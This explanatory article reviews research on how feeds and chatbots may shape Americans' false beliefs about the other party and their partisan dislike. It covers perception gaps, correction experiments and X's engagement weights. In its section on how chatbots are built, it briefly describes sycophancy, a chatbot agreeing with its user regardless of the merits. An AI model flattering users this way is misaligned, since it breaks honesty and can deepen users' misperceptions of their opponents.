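# Auditing recommender systems and chatbots for political misperception and polarisation

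## What are political misperception and polarisation, and how could a feed or a chatbot affect them?

People increasingly learn about politics, including about the other party's supporters, from recommender systems and chatbots. A recommender system chooses and orders the posts in a user's feed, while a chatbot writes its own answers. An audit systematically tests what either one shows or tells people and how that affects them. Political audits look in particular at whether these systems lead people to hold false beliefs about the other party's supporters or to dislike them.

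Most of this research comes from the United States, where the great majority of people identify with or lean towards one of two parties. Researchers call that party the person's in-party and the opposing one the out-party. The terms are harder to apply in countries with five or six parties, and results from American samples may not hold there.

### Disagreement, dislike and false belief

The word "polarisation" is often used for three different things. Issue polarisation is the distance between the two parties' supporters on issues such as abortion or taxes. Affective polarisation is their dislike of each other, calculated as warmth towards the in-party minus warmth towards the out-party. Warmth is usually measured with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks for a rating between 0 and 100 degrees. The third is misperception, a belief about what a group thinks, does or is like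 that differs from what the group's members report or do. For example, *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* (Druckman, Green and Iyengar, 2023) cites a survey in which respondents thought that 31.7 per cent of Democrats were lesbian, gay or bisexual, when the true share in the sample was 6.3 per cent.

A person's policy views, feelings towards the other party and beliefs about its members can change separately. Suppose a Democrat favours stricter gun laws, rates Republicans at 20 degrees on a feeling thermometer, and believes that 80 per cent of them oppose background checks for gun buyers, when the real figure is 40. Reading a reliable poll may correct her estimate without reducing her dislike. If a Republican neighbour helps her through an illness, she may come to like Republicans more but still believe the wrong figure. A burglary may change her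 mind about gun laws without affecting her estimate or her feelings.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American adults discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot told to play a supporter of one party and to agree or disagree with them. Compared with people who talked to an agreeing character from their own party, those who talked to an agreeing character from the out-party ended up 4.3 degrees warmer towards the out-party and placed it about 11 points closer to themselves on the issue. Their own position did not move, and most of the changes had disappeared a month later. It is unclear whether they now placed the out-party more accurately, since people can underestimate their distance from the out-party as well as overestimate it.

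Disagreement and dislike have also changed differently over the decades. In a study reported in *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards* (University of Cambridge, 2026), Cambridge researchers sorted Americans into a left-leaning and a right-leaning group by their answers on issues, ignoring party labels. The distance between the groups grew by 64 per cent from 1988 to 2024, but hardly at all before 2008. Most of the growth came from the left-leaning group becoming more socially liberal. By contrast, Druckman and colleagues describe dislike as rising without reversals over the same era.

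### The long rise in dislike

The usual source for the American trend is the American National Election Studies, a survey series that began in 1948. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, used it to calculate that the average partisan rated the in-party 27.4 degrees above the out-party in 1978 and 56.3 degrees above it in 2020. A straight line fitted to the 17 surveys rises by 5.6 degrees a decade. The United States had the steepest rise of the twelve developed democracies they compared, although the difference from Switzerland was not statistically significant. Affective polarisation rose less in four other countries and fell in six, including Britain, Germany and Japan.

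Almost all of the American change is in how people feel about the other party. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* gives average in-party warmth as 70.7 degrees in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024, while out-party warmth fell from 48.0 to 20.6. Part of that drop may come from a change in how people take the survey. According to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), people who fill in the questionnaire alone rate the out-party 6 to 8 degrees lower than people who talk to an interviewer. But even in interviews alone, the rating fell from 48 to 26, or roughly half a degree a year. Good Authority also warns against reading a low rating as hatred, because respondents who hear "the Republican Party" may think of its leaders and activists rather than Republicans they might meet.

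Affective polarisation began rising long before social media, so feeds cannot have started it. Boxell and colleagues found that countries where online news use grew more did not generally see affective polarisation rise faster. The rise was most strongly associated with growing divisions between politicians and a growing non-white share of the population. The study covered twelve countries, which is too few to establish cause, and comparing national trends could easily miss a modest effect. Druckman and colleagues put more weight on "sorting", the process by which ideology, race and religion have come to line up with party. They conclude from the American literature that newer media contribute, but that the effect seems small.

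A small effect can still be worth measuring, and comparing it with the yearly trend helps show its size. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during the 2024 election campaign. The changes narrowed the gap between in-party and out-party ratings by about 1.5 degrees, which is as much as the gap has grown, on average, in two and a half years. This does not mean that a new ranking would return the country to where it was two and a half years earlier.

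### How a feed and a chatbot work

A feed selects from far more posts than anyone could read. According to X, its For You feed first gathers candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and from a worldwide pool of posts by everyone else. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. The system combines those predictions into one score per post and ranks the posts by score. It also filters out some posts. Ordering posts by predicted reactions such as clicks, replies, shares and likes is called engagement-based ranking.

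Companies choose what their feeds predict for business reasons. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, they tune feeds for outcomes such as session length and the number of return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. None of these outcomes is political, so if a feed favours hostile political posts, it is probably because people react to them.

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. They first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. This model can imitate almost any kind of writing but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then ask people to rate or compare sample answers, and train the model further so that it is more likely to produce answers like those rated highly. They now use other kinds of training too, and add written instructions and web search. The ratings still matter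 for political questions, because people may prefer an answer that flatters their side to one that corrects them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the merits.

The two systems could therefore mislead people in different ways. A feed can mislead without any false statements if the posts that draw the most reactions come from the out-party's angriest members, because a user may assume these members are typical of the party. Druckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which partisans rated moderate members of the other party, extreme members, or just "Democrats" or "Republicans". The ratings of the plain party names matched those of the extreme members, even though most partisans in the data were moderates. People seemed to have an extremist in mind already. A chatbot, by contrast, makes statements about the out-party,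 which can be wrong or can correct a mistaken user. It can also agree with whatever the user already thinks.

### From training objective to feeling

Four things must happen in order for a feed or a chatbot to raise affective polarisation through false beliefs. The training objective must favour certain content, and that content must reach users as posts or answers. The content must then change what users believe about the out-party, and the new belief must make them like the out-party less. Hardly any studies observe all four steps.

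| Kind of study | What researchers do | What they can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Feed audit | Record what real or scripted accounts see, and compare it with a feed ordered another way | How the ranking changes the posts shown |
| Chatbot audit | Put set questions to a chatbot and check the answers against survey data | What the chatbot says |
| Perception survey | Ask people to describe the out-party, and compare with what its members report | What people believe |
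| Correction experiment | Give some people accurate figures about the out-party | Whether a changed belief changes feelings |
| Re-ranking experiment | Alter real users' feeds through a browser extension | How the posts shown change beliefs and feelings |
| Conversation experiment | Assign people at random to different chatbots or topics | How what is said changes beliefs and feelings |

(A scripted account is one that researchers run to imitate a user.)

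Evidence about what a feed's ranking selects does not establish how the feed affects users' political opinions. For example, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that ranking tweets by what users say they want, instead of using Twitter's engagement-based ranking, would reduce the amount of angry, partisan and out-group hostile content. But users might skim past such posts, discount them, or have formed their opinion of the out-party years ago from television.

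We also can't tell from a change in feelings how it came about. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people's ratings of the two parties moved closer together, but the researchers found no effect on how common people thought support for violence was among partisans. The altered feeds may have corrected some other belief, or they may have reduced hostility without changing any belief, since people can become less hostile just from seeing fewer insults.

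Researchers disagree about whether misperceptions of the opposing party cause hostility towards it. Ahler and Sood found that correcting mistaken beliefs about who belongs to the out-party reduced hostility, a result that *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites in support of such corrections. In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) found no consistent effect on animosity in experiments that changed 2,846 Americans' perceptions of the out-party's demographics, policy attitudes and support for undemocratic practices. They also followed 9,810 people over time and found that individuals' perceptions of the out-party varied considerably, which suggests that many people hold these beliefs too loosely for them to cause much hostility. An audit that finds a chatbot misdescribing Republicans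 has therefore found an error worth fixing, but it has not shown that the error makes anyone like Republicans less.

Conversation experiments can test whether a chatbot changes people's feelings, but they do not show what people hear from chatbots in ordinary use. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), warmth towards the out-party rose by 4.3 degrees after chatbot conversations, and affective polarisation fell among both Democrats and Republicans. This is good evidence that talking to a chatbot can shift feelings. However, Kim and colleagues assigned their chatbot its party and opinion. A commercial chatbot's behaviour depends on its developer's training and instructions, so someone has to record what it says in practice.

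Partisan dislike may also produce misperceptions, as well as follow from them. Druckman and colleagues cite work showing that people with strong partisan dislikes more readily believe false stories that suit their side. The feed also uses people's reactions to make its next predictions. People who write posts adapt to what the ranking promotes, and no experiment on a few thousand users' feeds can capture that effect.

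### Does dislike lead to undemocratic acts or violence?

Many people worry about affective polarisation mainly because of what they expect it to cause, and some scholars see it as a direct danger to democracy. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021), in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*, linked affective polarisation to weaker support for rules such as checks and balances. *Political Polarization and Political Violence* argues that it leads people to dehumanise their opponents and see politics as a fight that one side must lose, and that violence then becomes more acceptable and more frequent. Its evidence is a survey of 1,899 US residents and a comparison of countries over time.

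Others doubt that dislike is the cause. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood raised and lowered dislike experimentally, using a game in which people had to trust a member of the other party, and found no effect on support for democratic norms. A review by James Druckman, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, and colleagues found "scant evidence" of a direct link with democratic decline in the United States. When he and others added data from the Biden years to the earlier analysis, the relationship was still statistically significant but very small. In another study, people's dislike of the out-party did not predict whether, a year and a half later, they said they would break the law or use violence over a contested election. Only 2.3 per cent said they were very likely to engage in violence. Support for violence can be higher when people are asked about a particular person. Good Authority's *Here’s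 new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) reports that many Americans will support aggression or even violence against the figure they hate most.

The largest experiment on whether partisan animosity drives antidemocratic attitudes found evidence on both sides. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu et al. (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tested 25 short online treatments on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three reduced animosity, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. If dislike were the main cause of those attitudes, far more of the treatments should have reduced them. Yet the treatments that lowered animosity also tended to make people less willing to back undemocratic candidates from their own party, which is arguably how ordinary voters do most damage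 to democracy.

The American results may not apply elsewhere. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies, published in 2026, in which some participants had to list things they had in common with supporters of the party they liked least. Across the whole sample, the exercise made people less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles, but it had no clear effect in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, thinks that American hostility may now be too entrenched for such a short task to change. If so, the American null results would be only weak evidence about whether the hostility is harmless.

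Researchers disagree less about whether affective polarisation affects private life. Even the experiments by Broockman, Kalla and Westwood found that it changed how comfortable people were with having supporters of the other party as friends or neighbours.

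## How are false beliefs about the other party measured?

To measure a misperception, researchers ask members of a group about themselves and ask other people to estimate the members' answers. They then subtract the members' average from the average estimate, and the difference is the perception gap. If 30 per cent of Democrats want to cut police budgets and Republicans on average estimate 55 per cent, the gap is 25 percentage points.

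Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. If half of those Republicans had guessed 10 per cent and the other half 50, the gap would be zero, even though every guess was wrong by 20 points. Some studies therefore also report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of people's errors regardless of direction.

### What people get wrong

Since the early 1980s, the American National Election Studies has asked people to place themselves and the two parties on seven-point scales from most liberal to most conservative. Bordalo, Tabellini and Yang (2020), in *Stereotypes and Politics*, compared people's own positions with those they gave the parties on six topics, including defence spending and aid to minorities. Democrats and Republicans were about 1 point apart on average, but respondents thought they were 1.7 points apart. Respondents saw a difference 0.2 to 0.3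 points larger on the issue they named as the country's most important problem.

People also misjudge who belongs to each party. In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) asked 1,000 Americans to estimate what share of each party's supporters belonged to each of four groups that people associate with that party.

| Group | Average estimate (%) | Measured share (%) | Perception gap (points) |
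|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are black | 41.9 | 23.9 | 18.0 |
| Democrats in a trade union | 39.3 | 10.5 | 28.8 |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7 | 6.3 | 25.4 |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 28.7 | 8.7 | 20.0 |
| Republicans earning over $250,000 a year | 38.2 | 2.2 | 36.0 |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 41.6 | 34.3 | 7.3 |
| Republicans from the South | 40.4 | 35.7 | 4.7 |
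| Republicans aged 65 or over | 39.1 | 21.3 | 17.8 |

Ahler and Sood's headline figure is that people overestimate the size of these groups by 342 per cent on average. They divide the gap between each group's estimated and true share by the true share, which gives very small groups a lot of weight. High earners alone account for 60 per cent of the sum of these percentages, and without them the average would be 157 per cent. The simple average of the eight gaps is about 20 percentage points.

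People made larger errors about the other party, but they were wrong about their own too. Republicans thought a third of Republicans earned over $250,000, while Democrats thought 44 per cent did. For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed politics most closely made the biggest errors. Ahler and Sood suspect the news media spread these images of the parties, but they did not test this.

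Beliefs about whether the other party will follow democratic rules matter because people who expect their opponents to cheat may cheat first. Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023) call this the subversion dilemma. They surveyed 1,973 Americans about actions that would undermine democracy to a party's advantage, and found that partisans overestimated the out-party's willingness to take them. People who thought the out-party was more willing to take these actions were also more willing to take them themselves.

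A meta-perception is what a person believes the other side thinks of the person's own side. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, asked a representative sample of 1,056 people and a second sample of 2,707 how they saw the out-party and how they thought it saw them. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanised each other about equally, and each side thought the other's hostility was about twice as strong as it was. Using survey data from the 2020 election, Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024), in *Why partisans feel hated*, found that partisans did rate the out-party low, at about 18 to 22 degrees on a feeling thermometer, but most people expected even lower ratings.

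People also misjudge how the other side will react to particular actions. *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) measured this with descriptions of political manoeuvres, such as forcing a governor from the opposing party to disclose tax records. Some participants read that their own party was doing this and estimated how much a member of the opposing party would dislike it. Others read that the opposing party was doing it and gave their own reaction. In a nationally representative sample of 536 people, the estimates were clearly too high. The error was equivalent to expecting a rating of about 68 out of 100 when the true one is 50.

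In an earlier experiment, participants made nearly the same error about two parties known only as "Party A" and "Party B", so the error does not depend on particular beliefs about Democrats or Republicans. But Lees and Cikara found no evidence of error when a party was giving up an advantage, for example by making a redistricting board it controlled more balanced. People seem to overestimate hostility only when the parties are competing. In *The general fault in our fault lines*, Ruggeri, Tunte and colleagues repeated the study with 10,207 people in 26 countries and again found overly negative beliefs, so the error is not limited to Americans.

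### A formula for exaggeration

Perception gaps are hard to compare across questions. An error of half a point is more serious if the parties are half a point apart than if they are three points apart. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, use a formula from the economist Pedro Bordalo's work on stereotypes that takes this into account:

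estimated mean of group A = (1 + γ) × true mean of A − γ × true mean of B

The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for the amount of exaggeration. It equals the error about group A divided by the true difference between the groups:

γ = (estimated mean of A − true mean of A) ÷ (true mean of A − true mean of B)

Suppose group A's true mean on a seven-point scale is 5 and group B's is 3. If people estimate A's mean at 5.8, they are 0.8 too high, and dividing that error by the true gap of 2 points gives a γ of 0.4. If they exaggerate B's position to the same degree, they will place it at 2.2 and see a gap of 3.6 points instead of 2.

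When γ is zero, people place a group correctly on average. When it is above zero, they place it too far from the other group, and when it is below zero, they place it too close to the other group or even beyond it. If γ were −0.5 for both groups, people would place both at 4 and see no difference between them.

The formula makes beliefs about one party depend on what the other party is like. It is based on the theory that people asked about a group think first of whatever sets it apart. For example, about 2 per cent of Republicans earn over $250,000, against roughly 0.5 per cent of Democrats. Rich Republicans therefore come to mind easily, and respondents overestimate how many there are, exaggerating a real difference between the parties.

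Bordalo and colleagues used the end of the Cold War to test whether attention strengthens this effect. After 1991, Americans worried less about defence and more about domestic problems. They also began to exaggerate the parties' differences less on defence and more on domestic issues. Changes in the parties' real positions did not fully explain this shift. The opposite happened after the attacks of September 2001. Dislike of the out-party alone does not easily explain these changes, though politicians may also have changed which differences they stressed.

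If γ is the same for both parties, the perceived difference between them is (1 + 2γ) times the true one. The election surveys' averages, a perceived difference of 1.7 points and a true one of about 1 point, therefore imply a γ of roughly 0.35. Jeoung and colleagues, who also calculate γ for language models, get an average of 0.44 for people on ten questions from the same survey series. The standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average, was 1.16, so γ for any one question may be far from the average.

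Some of that spread may come from the formula itself. If the true means are 4.1 and 4.0 and people estimate the first at 4.3, γ is 2, even though their estimate is only 0.2 points too high. An average γ can also hide errors that go in the same direction for both parties. If the true means are 5 and 3 and people estimate them at 5.4 and 3.4, γ is 0.2 for one party and −0.2 for the other, which averages to zero. A study should therefore report the perception gaps as well.

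### Measuring the feelings that go with the beliefs

To find out whether false beliefs go together with dislike, researchers need a separate measure of feeling. They usually use the thermometer gap, which is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party. Someone who rates their own party at 80 degrees and the other party at 20 has a gap of 60. The gap falls to 56 if the rating of the other party rises to 24, but also if the rating of their own party falls to 76. In the second case, a feed or a chatbot would appear to have reduced polarisation when it had only made the person think less of their own party. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the two ratings separately.

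Social distance questions ask how people would feel about contact with the other side. Ahler and Sood asked partisans how happy or unhappy they would be if a relative married a supporter of the out-party, or if a neighbour put up a sign for one of its politicians. These questions are more concrete than a thermometer, but the answers can reflect dislike of political talk as well as dislike of a party. For example, one question described a colleague who supported the Tea Party or the Occupy movement and enjoyed discussing politics at work. Few people said they would be happy about any of these situations, and 93 per cent of partisans scored in the more hostile half of the scale.

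Some researchers combine the two measures by first converting each to standard deviations (SD), which express a change relative to the spread of answers. In their feed experiment, Stray and colleagues used an index that included both thermometer and social distance questions. It fell by 0.027 SD, a very small change.

### How far can the perception gap be trusted?

The "true" value in these studies also comes from a survey. Ahler and Sood compared estimates made in 2015 with surveys from 2012. That three-year difference hardly matters for a gap of 30 points but could matter for one of 5. Dishonest answers are a bigger problem when the question is about hostility or violence. If people understate how much they dislike the out-party, those who expect strong dislike will look more mistaken than they are. Ratings of the out-party also shift by 6 to 8 degrees depending on whether people fill in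 a questionnaire or speak to an interviewer, which could change a meta-perception gap by as much.

Some studies do not use members' answers about themselves. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) reused the earlier questions to compare how willing Democrats think Republicans are to undermine democracy with how willing Republicans think their own party is. Because people also misjudge their own party, this shows how far the two sides disagree about Republicans, but not which side is right.

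Guessing causes a different kind of error. Blind guesses on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50, far above the true share of any small group. If 70 per cent of people knew how many Republicans earn over $250,000 and the rest guessed blindly, the average estimate would be about 17 per cent instead of the true 2.2 per cent. On a seven-point scale, blind guesses average 4, which usually lies between the two parties' positions, so guessing makes people seem to exaggerate less than they do.

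Blind guessing by a minority of respondents cannot explain Ahler and Sood's results, because over 70 per cent of respondents overestimated six of the eight shares. Ahler and Sood also ran an online experiment to test whether people were just bad at percentages. One group had to divide each party into categories that added up to 100, such as black, white, Latino and other. This reduced the average error by only about 2 points out of 23, although estimates of the share of Democrats who are black fell from 36 to 28 per cent. Another group saw each category's true share of the American population before estimating its share of the party, and their estimates went up.

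Partisans may also give answers they do not believe in order to insult the out-party or praise their own. Researchers call this partisan cheerleading, or expressive responding. Paying people for accuracy should discourage it, because an insult would cost them money. Ahler and Sood offered 5 cents for each estimate within 5 points of the truth, but the estimates were no more accurate. The payment was tiny, though the survey otherwise paid only 25 cents, and fewer than 100 people received the offer, so the test could have missed a moderate amount of cheerleading. But cheerleading would not explain why people exaggerate the stereotypes of their own party.

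The most serious doubt concerns the question about opinions, because respondents to the election survey are asked where "the Republican Party" stands, while the true value comes from ordinary people who call themselves Republicans. Suppose a respondent correctly thinks that the party's politicians are at 6 on the scale and its voters at 5. If she takes the question to be about politicians and answers 6, the researchers will record a misperception of one point. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but argue that it does not affect their results unless it varies between issues and changes differently over time. That defence works for their comparison of the years before and after the Cold War, but is much weaker for the overall level of exaggeration, including a γ of 0.35 or 0.44, because confusion between politicians and voters could produce part of it.

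Asking about "the typical Republican voter" is clearer. Ahler and Sood asked about each party's supporters, and report evidence that people were not thinking of politicians when they answered. Their figures are therefore better evidence of false beliefs about ordinary partisans, though they concern who those partisans are rather than what they want. The two kinds of belief are related. In a California poll, the people who most overestimated the share of Democrats belonging to stereotypically Democratic groups also gave higher estimates of the share taking the liberal side on an issue, by 13 percentage points, than the people who exaggerated least.

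### Does correcting a false belief reduce hostility?

Ahler and Sood tested whether misperceptions cause hostility in an online correction experiment with 1,036 participants. Partisans who learned the true make-up of the out-party rated it 6.4 degrees warmer than a control group did. They were also 6.6 percentage points less likely to place its typical supporter at the extreme end of a policy scale. Their ratings of the in-party did not change.

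However, a third group estimated the shares without seeing the correct answers, and they became warmer too. Seeing the true figures added only 1.5 degrees, which could easily be chance. Ahler and Sood think writing down a number makes people notice how implausible their mental picture of the party is. If so, beliefs do affect feelings, but most of the warming came from answering the question rather than from the correction. Asking for estimates first may therefore change the feelings that a survey is meant to measure.

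In a second experiment with 821 people, the correction reduced social distance by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. Since Dias and colleagues found no consistent effect on animosity, correcting beliefs about who the out-party's supporters are, or what they want, seems to do little to make people like them.

Corrections seem to work better when they concern a threat and the study measures how people would respond to it. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found that each party's supporters overestimated the other side's support for violence by 245 to 442 per cent. These percentages are so large partly because real support is low. Learning the true figures reduced people's own support for violence by 34 per cent. In a further experiment, some of the effect remained about a month later.

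Braley and colleagues found a similar result for democratic rules. Partisans who learned that their opponents were more committed to these rules than they had thought became more committed themselves, and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. People who no longer expect the other party to break the rules have less reason to support breaking them first, but they may dislike that party as much as before.

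In the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, correcting misperceptions of the other side's views was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. But animosity fell most when treatments introduced people to likeable individuals with different politics or stressed an identity that both sides share. One of the corrections used a chatbot, though most of the treatments were short texts, videos or quizzes.

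Correcting meta-perceptions can also change what people think the other side is trying to do. After Lees and Cikara told participants how far they had overestimated the out-party's negative reactions, they were less likely to believe that the out-party was deliberately obstructive. The participants who had been most wrong changed most. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* cites other experiments in which correcting meta-perceptions reduced dehumanisation. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a study from a more violent conflict, in which Jewish and Arab citizens became more opposed to violence after learning that the other group overwhelmingly opposed it.

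Organisations that work to reduce polarisation have taken an interest in these results, and *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (Novak, 2025) offers them a guide to using corrections. The results call for caution, because people who have just learned that they were too harsh on the other side may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. Ahler and Sood tried to prevent this by presenting the task as a test of political knowledge, but no survey can rule it out. Researchers also tend to correct beliefs for which the truth is reassuring. A Democrat who expects Republicans to rate her party at 5 degrees may not feel much better about them after learning that they really rate it at about 20.

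## Why does ranking by engagement favour hostile political posts?

How much engagement-based ranking favours hostile political posts depends on which reactions the posts draw and how much weight the platform gives to each reaction. The most detailed evidence comes from X because it is the only major platform that publishes parts of its ranking code.

### The scoring rule

A post's score for a particular user is a weighted sum of the reactions that the model predicts:

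score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight the company gives to that reaction. Reactions that signal annoyance, such as reporting a post, have negative weights.

In 2023, Twitter (now X) published the weights its recommendation algorithm used, which the Knight First Amendment Institute described as a first for a major platform. In the original file, according to New York University's CSMaP, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. Twitter soon revised the file. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

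X released new code in January 2026 but, as VentureBeat reported, left the weights out. It restored them in a release that August. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code, the model predicts about sixty reactions and gives a reply a weight of 5 and a like 0.5. The weight for a reply rises to 20 if the post is an original one and the user and its author follow each other.

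X keeps changing these numbers. X user Mick read the early December code and reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like is worth 0.708. He also found labels for posts designed to attract replies, which would remove the points those posts get for predicted replies, but he could not confirm that X had switched this on.

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular user will react in each way, so a weight of 5 does not mean that one reply cancels out ten likes. JOPR points out that rare reactions need large weights to affect the score at all. Outsiders cannot see the predictions because X does not release the trained models. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that releasing them would violate users' privacy.

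### How an annoying post can win

Suppose the system has two posts to rank for a user who is a Democrat. One is a local journalist's good news about a library, which the user has a 20 per cent chance of liking and a 1 per cent chance of replying to. The other is a Republican politician's insult about Democrats, which the user has a 1 per cent chance of liking and a 5 per cent chance of arguing with in a reply. These probabilities are invented, and the table leaves out all other reactions unless noted.

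| Weights used | Library post | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's revised 2023 weights | 0.235 | 0.680 |
| X's August 2026 weights | 0.150 | 0.255 |
| August 2026, if the journalist and the user follow each other | 0.300 | 0.255 |
| August 2026, if the user has a 0.5 per cent chance of marking the insult "not interested" | 0.150 | 0.039 |

Under the 2023 weights, the insult scores almost three times as much as the library post, although she is twenty times more likely to like the library post. The lower reply weight of August 2026 shrinks the insult's lead but does not remove it. JOPR also found that X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. If the insult came from such an account, it would score 0.191, still more than the library post.

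The last row uses −43.2, the August weight that Mick gives for "not interested". With a weight that large, even a small chance that she presses the button pushes the insult down the ranking. The formula therefore favours posts that make people argue without making them ask to see less, rather than annoying posts in general. If a user replies to every provocation and never presses "not interested", little lowers the score of the next one.

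### Does hostility draw reactions?

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the out-party about twice as often as posts about the in-party. Each additional word referring to the out-party, such as the name of one of its politicians, raised the odds of a share by 67 per cent, nearly five times the effect of negative emotional language. On Facebook, posts about the out-party drew "angry" reactions in particular.

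The angry reactions suggest that many of these posts attacked the other party, but a post can mention a party without attacking it. The study also can't show that these words caused the sharing, since politicians may mention their opponents most when something important has happened.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the control group, and what they wrote became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, toxicity made people curious. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that toxic content holds attention, and they show why a company might hesitate to remove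 it. But much toxic content has nothing to do with politics, and a polite post can still be hostile to the other party.

Hostile posts can draw reactions from both supporters and opponents. When a Republican senator attacks Democrats, his supporters may share the post because they enjoy it, and Democrats may reply because they are furious. Rathje and colleagues counted shares, which probably came mostly from supporters. The insult in the example above ranks higher because it draws angry replies. An engagement score adds both kinds of reaction together, even though supporters may be glad they saw the post and opponents may wish they hadn't.

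### What X users value and what X promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared what X promotes with what its users say matters to them. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants answered a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure.

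A browser extension recorded two X feeds for each participant. The Following feed contains posts from accounts the person follows, while X selects and ranks the posts in the For You feed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers could then calculate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. They looked only at followed accounts, so the result cannot be due to posts by strangers.

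They compared each participant's ranking of the values with other rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The values in posts from followed accounts matched participants' own values moderately well, at 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The values that X promoted correlated with participants' own at −0.15, which is weak but clearly below zero.

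| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that users thought X promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Users from both parties overestimated how closely X's choices matched their values. A replication again found a clear difference between the parties, with a correlation of −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. There is therefore better evidence that X's feed runs against Democrats' values than that it runs against everyone's.

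Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but replies followed a different pattern, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of the reactions in the data, but they would have supplied between half and two-thirds of the combined points from likes, reposts and replies if the 2023 weights still applied and the model's predictions matched what people did. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts could then be shown more of them and argue again.

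This loop is plausible, but the study did not observe it. Epstein and colleagues followed people's reactions for only 24 hours and had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those were replies, the finding about replies is based on about 65 reactions. They call for a causal test.

The difference between the parties could also have a simpler cause. X promoted posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. Republicans tend to value tradition and security more than Democrats do. The analysis appears to compare everyone with the same promotion figures. If so, X would look less aligned with Democrats even if no Democrat had ever replied in anger. Epstein and colleagues also found that reactions across the platform matched Republicans' values better, so other people's likes and reposts may have pushed the feed towards those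 values.

The study also did not measure hostility. A post that praises a town's police expresses the value of security without attacking anyone, and an insult can express almost any value. The study is good evidence that a feed trained on reactions can fail to match what users say they care about, but only indirect evidence that the feed promotes attacks on the other party.

Likes and reposts made up most of the reactions in the study and went mainly to posts that matched people's values. Some accounts of the study overstate its findings. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), for example, reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with.

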